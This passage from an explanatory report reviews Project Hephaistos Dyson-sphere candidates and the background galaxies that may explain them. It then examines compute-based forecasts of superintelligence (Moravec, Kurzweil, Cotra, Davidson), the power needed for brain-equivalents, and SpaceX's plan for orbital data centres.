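2. They compared each star's brightness at visible and infrared wavelengths with 220,745 models of stars partly enclosed by Dyson spheres. The model spheres had temperatures of 100 to 700 kelvins and captured at least a tenth of the star's light. About 11,000 stars matched a model well.
3. A neural network removed stars surrounded by clouds of dust and gas, which also glow in the infrared.
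4. Further checks removed stars with weak signals, natural explanations or overlapping neighbours.

Seven candidates remained, all M dwarfs (small, dim, red stars). Suazo and colleagues found no easy natural explanation for the extra infrared light but stressed that brightness measurements alone cannot prove that a Dyson sphere exists.

The most likely explanation is that distant galaxies lie behind the stars. WISE blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy close to the line of sight can make a star appear to have an infrared glow. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reports radio sources near three of the seven stars, labelled A, B and G. Galaxies with active black holes often emit steady radio waves, which M dwarfs rarely do.

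Ren and colleagues suggested that rare galaxies called hot dust-obscured galaxies could account for all seven candidates, but they miscalculated the density of these galaxies as 9 × 10^-6 per square arcsecond. The sky has about one per 31 square degrees, which is 2.5 × 10^-9 per square arcsecond. At that density, about 1.4 of 5 million stars should have one within 6 arcseconds by chance, and about 4 should within 10 arcseconds. These galaxies could therefore explain several of the candidates, and perhaps all of them if other dusty galaxies contributed.

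The team's next paper, *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025), reports sharper observations of the radio source near G, made with networks of linked telescopes. The source is a background galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. The telescopes detected no radio emission from the star itself.

The latest follow-up is Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, whose authors include three members of the original search team. They studied the six other candidates and three that the project had found since. If the infrared light comes from a star, its centre should coincide with the star's position. The researchers calculated where each star had been when WISE observed it, measured the distance to the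 centre of the infrared light, and looked for faint neighbours in more sensitive images. The results were:

| Candidates | Evidence of a background source |
|---|---|
| G | Confirmed by the earlier radio images |
| B, C | Significant |
| A | Suggestive |
| E, F, H, J | Marginal |
| D, I | None obvious |

D and I remain unexplained, but that alone is not a sign of technology. A galaxy almost exactly behind a star would leave no measurable offset, and Ren and colleagues call for new observations to look for such a galaxy.

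The searches can detect only very large users of energy. The model spheres around Sun-like stars capture at least a tenth of the Sun's output, which corresponds to a Kardashev index of at least 1.96. A civilisation that used a millionth of the Sun's output, as Musk proposes, would be 100,000 times too faint. The searches could also miss a civilisation whose radiators were well below 100 kelvins, because most of its heat would leave at wavelengths too long for WISE to observe. The limit of one star in 100,000 would still allow about a million Dyson spheres in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

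The lack of confirmed detections is evidence that large, warm energy users are uncommon, but it doesn't show why. Technological civilisations may be rare, or they may be common but use little energy, or heat and other limits may stop them early. Gurovich offers his conundrum as an explanation for the failed searches. A confirmed Dyson sphere would refute his claim that Type II is out of reach, but more failed searches could not confirm it, because a galaxy with no other civilisations would look the same.

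## Forecasting superintelligence and its resource needs

Astronomers have no confirmed example of a civilisation that harnesses the energy output of a star. Forecasts of when a superintelligence might appear, or how much power it would need, therefore have to start from the human brain and present hardware.

### Waiting for hardware to match the brain

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Based on robot-vision programs that also detected edges and movement, he estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching all of it would take 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach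 that speed in the 2020s.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations per second as his estimate of the human brain's capacity. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that figure by around 2020 and a machine to pass as human in conversation by 2029. He also predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. Kurzweil inferred intelligence directly from the number of operations, as Musk did in his post.

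The hardware forecasts have held up fairly well. By Sharma's figures, an Nvidia B200 chip draws about a kilowatt and peaks at 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, 40 times what Moravec thought a brain needed. On 4-bit numbers it passes Kurzweil's figure of 10^16, though it costs far more than $1,000.

But even chips that reached these speeds needed a trained model to be intelligent, and neither forecast included the computation that training takes. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) states that training a leading language model occupies hundreds of thousands of chips for several months, while a handful of racks can run the finished model. Kurzweil's 2029 date could still be right, but not because of the speed of a $1,000 computer.

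### Forecasts from training compute

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put training at the centre of her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She looked for quantities in biology that might indicate how much computation it would take to train such a system. One was a human upbringing:

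10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra based another estimate on evolution, for which she estimated that all the nervous systems in our ancestry had together performed about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to intermediate estimates, based on how much data a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need. She then forecast when falling computing prices, better algorithms and larger budgets would make the training affordable. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

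The upbringing figure has already failed as a threshold. Meta's Llama 2 70B took nearly that much computation to train and scored only 30% on MMLU-Pro. Sharma estimates the largest training runs of 2026 at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the upbringing figure. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, so its failure does little to undermine the rest of her forecast. The larger problem is that her anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and biological evidence does not establish which one applies.

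Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, more effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of cognitive tasks. Some of those tasks are research into chips and algorithms, so automating them makes effective compute grow faster. Automation also speeds up economic growth, which pays for more hardware. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them.

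That estimate is hard to check, because economists have no agreed way to measure what share of tasks AI could do. The model also works only if effective compute predicts capability. Effective compute has to include gains in efficiency, because training FLOP alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, but researchers disagree widely about how large those gains are.

More recent forecasts rely less on biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its 2026 updates on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. These measure what the systems do and what people will pay for it, so forecasters don't need to know how many operations a brain performs. The measures are imperfect because task lengths depend on which tasks the testers choose and revenue depends on prices. Such forecasts still treat compute as one of the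 causes of progress.

### How much power a billion brains would take

The throughput equation can also run backwards, from a required amount of computing to the power it needs:

P = N × b / η

N is the number of brain-equivalents, b is the FLOP per second assumed for one brain, and η (eta) is the hardware's FLOP per joule, or 1/ε. For a billion brain-equivalents at 10^16 FLOP per second each, on hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule:

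1. 10^9 × 10^16 = 10^25 FLOP per second.
2. 10^25 / 10^12 = 10^13 joules per second, or 10^13 watts.

That is about half of humanity's present power. Other plausible inputs give very different answers:

| FLOP per second for one brain | FLOP per joule | Power for a billion brain-equivalents (watts) | Compared with humanity's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^13 | 10^11 | 0.5% |
| 10^15 | 10^12 | 10^12 | 5% |
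| 10^16 | 10^12 | 10^13 | about half |
| 10^17 | 10^12 | 10^14 | 5 times |

The highest answer is a thousand times the lowest because the estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by a factor of 100 and the hardware's efficiency by a factor of 10. Including Carlsmith's lowest estimate for the brain, 10^13 FLOP per second, would widen the range by another factor of 100. Neuroscientists cannot yet narrow the brain estimates by measurement, as engineers can with a chip's efficiency.

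The choice of a billion for N matters just as much, because the estimated power is proportional to N. A superintelligence might need the operations of a thousand brains or of a trillion, and nothing in the formula supports one number over another.

### Sharma's ceilings for Types I to III

Sharma applies the equation to each of Kardashev's types, with 10^16 FLOP per second for a brain and 10^12 FLOP per joule. His Type II uses the Sun's actual output, and his Type III uses Kardashev's original figure instead of Sagan's:

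| Civilisation | Power (watts) | FLOP per second if all power goes to computing | Brain-equivalents | Brain-equivalents if 1% of power does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2025 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^9 | 2.0 × 10^7 |
| Type I | 10^16 | 10^28 | 10^12 | 10^10 |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^31 |

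Each row is the power multiplied by a constant, so the table contains no evidence about power and intelligence beyond what went into the constant. It also assumes 2026 hardware, though a civilisation able to surround a star would presumably have better chips.

A tenfold error in any input changes the result tenfold. World power is known to within a few per cent, and the allowance for cooling and other overheads varies only from 1.1 to 1.5. The share of data-centre computing that goes to AI is much less certain. Sharma treats the share of power that a civilisation spends on computing as a policy choice that could fall anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. He puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction, but Carlsmith's lowest figure for the brain is already three orders of magnitude below Sharma's.

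Sharma describes as robust his conclusion that the Earth "already supplies tens of millions" of digital brain-equivalents, but this conflicts with his own estimates. His estimate of AI computing in 2024 comes to between 180,000 and 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Reaching tens of millions would take about 1% of the world's energy, several times what data centres use.

Sharma also extends the growth of training runs to 2035, starting from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The last column below shows the energy that a single run would take if hardware stayed at 10^12 FLOP per joule:

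| Scenario | Growth per year | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) | Energy for that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.5-fold | 2.4 × 10^31 | 4% of a year's world supply |
| Better | 4.2-fold | 1.2 × 10^32 | 20% of a year's world supply |
| Optimistic | 10-fold | 3 × 10^35 | 500 years of world supply |

Sharma assumes that the energy used for training could plausibly grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2035, so the rest of the growth in computation would have to come from better hardware. The Current scenario needs hardware that performs roughly 10^14 FLOP per joule. The Optimistic scenario needs 10^18 to 10^19, close to the Landauer limit for ordinary computing at room temperature. Sharma treats this scenario as a stress test rather than a prediction.

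Sharma's figures for computing per person are just as sensitive to efficiency. One brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people would take half the world's energy at 10^13 FLOP per joule, 5% at 10^14 and 0.5% at 10^15. He assigns 10^13 to the Current scenario here, a tenth of the efficiency his training calculation requires.

### Musk's millionth of the Sun

With the same inputs, the 3.8 × 10^20 watts in Musk's post would support about 4 × 10^16 brain-equivalents, which could perform about 4.7 million times as many operations as the brains of all 8.1 billion people. "Much more than a million times" is therefore a fair description of the operations if a brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second, but at 10^17 the multiple falls to 470,000.

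The amount of computing a system uses does not directly measure its intelligence, and a huge increase in computing need not produce a proportional increase in anything a test can measure. For example, in the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to language models' test scores, five million times the training compute would raise a score of 50% to about 99.5%, though extending the equation that far is speculative.

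In an earlier note on the merger of SpaceX with his AI company xAI, Musk said that a millionth of the Sun's energy was "over a million times more energy than our civilisation currently uses" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk’s companies plan to build AI data centres, in space*). That is true, since the actual multiple is about 20 million. In his June post about the same fraction of sunlight, he applied the million-fold increase to intelligence instead.

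Business Today noted that the post gave no timeline. Musk's note described adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, and eventually a terawatt a year. At the higher rate, it would take 380 million years to reach a millionth of the Sun's output, even if every satellite lasted forever. The project would need factories in space that could build more factories. Metzger told Prisco that factories on the Moon could start a civilisation on the scale of the solar system in 20 to 70 years, for about a third of NASA's budget, but he admitted that the idea "sounds like science fiction".

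### Present demand

The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice their 2025 use and around 3% of the world's total. Its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the 2030 figure to 1,000 terawatt-hours, with AI facilities driving about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Using 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year means drawing an average of 114 gigawatts.

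The IEA also tracks 93 large sites built for AI, partly through satellite images. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that their combined capacity rose from below 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years, and that they could draw about 50 gigawatts once completed, comparable to Great Britain's power demand. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, 17 gigawatts supports at most 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second, or 1.7 million brain-equivalents.

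Growth on this scale barely changes the Kardashev index. If the world added 100 gigawatts of computing to its present 1.9 × 10^13 watts, K would rise by

log10(1 + 10^11 / (1.9 × 10^13)) / 10 = log10(1.0053) / 10 ≈ 0.0002

Computers running on those 100 gigawatts could perform 10^23 FLOP per second, between 9 and 56 times Sharma's estimate of the world's AI computing in 2024. The 2023 study that put humanity at 0.7276 on the Kardashev scale projects that growth in energy use of every kind will raise this to 0.7449 by 2060. That rise is about 75 times what the 100 gigawatts alone would add.

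### Data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the FCC, the US communications regulator, for up to a million orbital data centres (FCC, 2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). The deadlines are November 2033 for the first satellite, 2035 for a tenth of the total, 2038 for half and 2040 for the rest (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

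In his note, Musk argued that the Earth cannot meet AI's demand for electricity, even in the near term, without hardship for communities and the environment. A satellite in a suitable orbit has almost constant sunlight and needs no water for cooling. He calculated that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton supporting 100 kilowatts of computing, would add 100 gigawatts each year with no ongoing maintenance. He estimated that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years.

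Other companies have similar plans. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) mentions Blue Origin's application for 51,600 satellites and a Google project that could launch as early as 2027.

Van Berkel's independent check supports part of SpaceX's case. Using Musk's weight figures, he calculates that launching a gigawatt of computing into orbit would cost $2 billion if the Starship rocket lowers the launch price to the expected $200 per kilogram. Building a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion. He also considers it plausible that simple radiators could cool a 100-kilowatt satellite.

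The weight implied by Musk's figures, 10 kilograms per kilowatt, is more doubtful. Turyshev (2026) calculated in *Orbital Data Centers* that a satellite would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators to supply one megawatt to its computers. With batteries, structure and other equipment, the satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At those weights, a million tonnes of satellites would supply 17 to 29 gigawatts instead of 100.

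Extra weight also raises the cost. Turyshev assumes that comparable infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital data centre can match that only if building and launching it cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. Launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that much on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket. If launching on Starship cost $200 per kilogram, that would leave $50 to $800 to build each kilogram of satellite.

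Lighter satellite designs might help. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the satellite, sandwiched between solar cells and radiators. This would remove the need for a separate solar-panel structure and much of the wiring.

Training a large model in orbit is harder than running one. In the usual method, each rack of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. After every step, the racks have to average the changes they have calculated, which sends a great deal of data across the network. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites arranged in a cube and linked by lasers like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites:

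1. Half the racks can send the other half 28,800 terabytes a second. The satellites can manage 10.
2. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500,000 FLOP for each byte that crosses the network.
3. The satellites can therefore train at no more than 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, while the racks reach about 2 × 10^21.

In orbit, similar chips on similar power would do about 1/400 of the work they would do on the ground. The throughput equation leaves out this loss because it includes the operations that hardware could perform, but not the time chips spend waiting for data. Google envisages lasers a hundred times as fast, which would bring the satellites up to at most a quarter of the ground rate. Van Berkel calls his model crude, but concludes that even ten years looks optimistic for competitive training in orbit. He is more hopeful about inference, which could run within one satellite.

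Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so if 100 gigawatts were launched each year, the total would level off at about 500 gigawatts and further launches would only replace losses. A million tonnes of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere each year. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 1% of that mass changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5 kelvins. The American Astronomical Society, Amazon's satellite subsidiary and the satellite operator Viasat asked the FCC to deny SpaceX's application, over concerns that included collisions and failed disposal. SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them. The FCC said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

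SpaceX is more cautious with investors than Musk's note suggests. In its filing with the US securities regulator, which van Berkel quotes, the company warns that the timeline for 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

### What watts can forecast

A site's power supply and the efficiency of its hardware limit how fast it can compute. A one-gigawatt site with hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule cannot exceed 10^21 FLOP per second, or 100,000 brain-equivalents at 10^16 FLOP per second each. Anyone who forecasts more computation from the same power needs to explain how the hardware will become more efficient.

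Forecasts can also be checked against lead times. Renewable power projects generally take one to five years, according to TechRadar, and transmission lines can take three to five times longer. The IEA reports shortages of memory chips, power equipment and the advanced packaging that joins chips together, and says that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. If a forecast requires 50 gigawatts of new AI computing next year, these delays are good grounds for rejecting it, whatever one thinks about intelligence.

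Large sites are also visible during construction, so their growth can give governments early warning that someone is preparing to compute on a new scale. Their purpose is harder to see. A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 83 gigawatt-hours at Sharma's efficiency, so a 1.2-gigawatt site could power more than 100 such runs in a year, but the same site could instead be used to serve video.

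Suppose a forecaster dates superintelligence from power use alone, assuming that it will arrive when data centres draw enough power for a billion brain-equivalents. The table of a billion brain-equivalents includes thresholds of 10^11 and 10^14 watts, which differ only in their assumptions about brains and chips. Data centres averaged 55 gigawatts in 2025, and the IEA projects that their use will double in about five years. If that pace continued, they would reach the lower threshold around 2029 and the higher one around 2079, so the choice of assumptions alone would move the forecast by fifty years.

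If the capacity of the 93 AI sites kept rising tenfold every two years, they would need half of humanity's present power in about five and a half years. That is very unlikely, given the lead times for grids and chips. Even a correct forecast of power would leave out algorithms, data and the unknown number of operations that a superintelligence needs.

### A capable system on little power

The human brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is possible at that power. Present hardware needs more, but not necessarily very much. If a superintelligence required the operations of a thousand brains, it would draw 10 megawatts at Sharma's values, or 100 kilowatts if a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and hardware reaches 10^13 FLOP per joule. The lower figure is less than the 120 kilowatts Van Berkel gives for one modern rack. Nobody knows whether a thousand brains' worth of computation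 would be enough for superintelligence, but nothing in physics rules it out.

Training a superintelligence would be easier to notice than running one. A large training run in 2026 that uses 83 gigawatt-hours over three months draws an average of 38 megawatts. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for four years, the same result would take about one gigawatt-hour, or an average of half a megawatt over three months. The first superintelligence would still probably come from a large site, because frontier models have generally taken far more compute than other models, and their developers also need compute for experiments.

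Later copies of a superintelligence would not need a gigawatt data centre, because anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can run it without repeating the training. A government that monitored such data centres might therefore detect preparations for the first superintelligence but miss a stolen copy running on a few rented racks.
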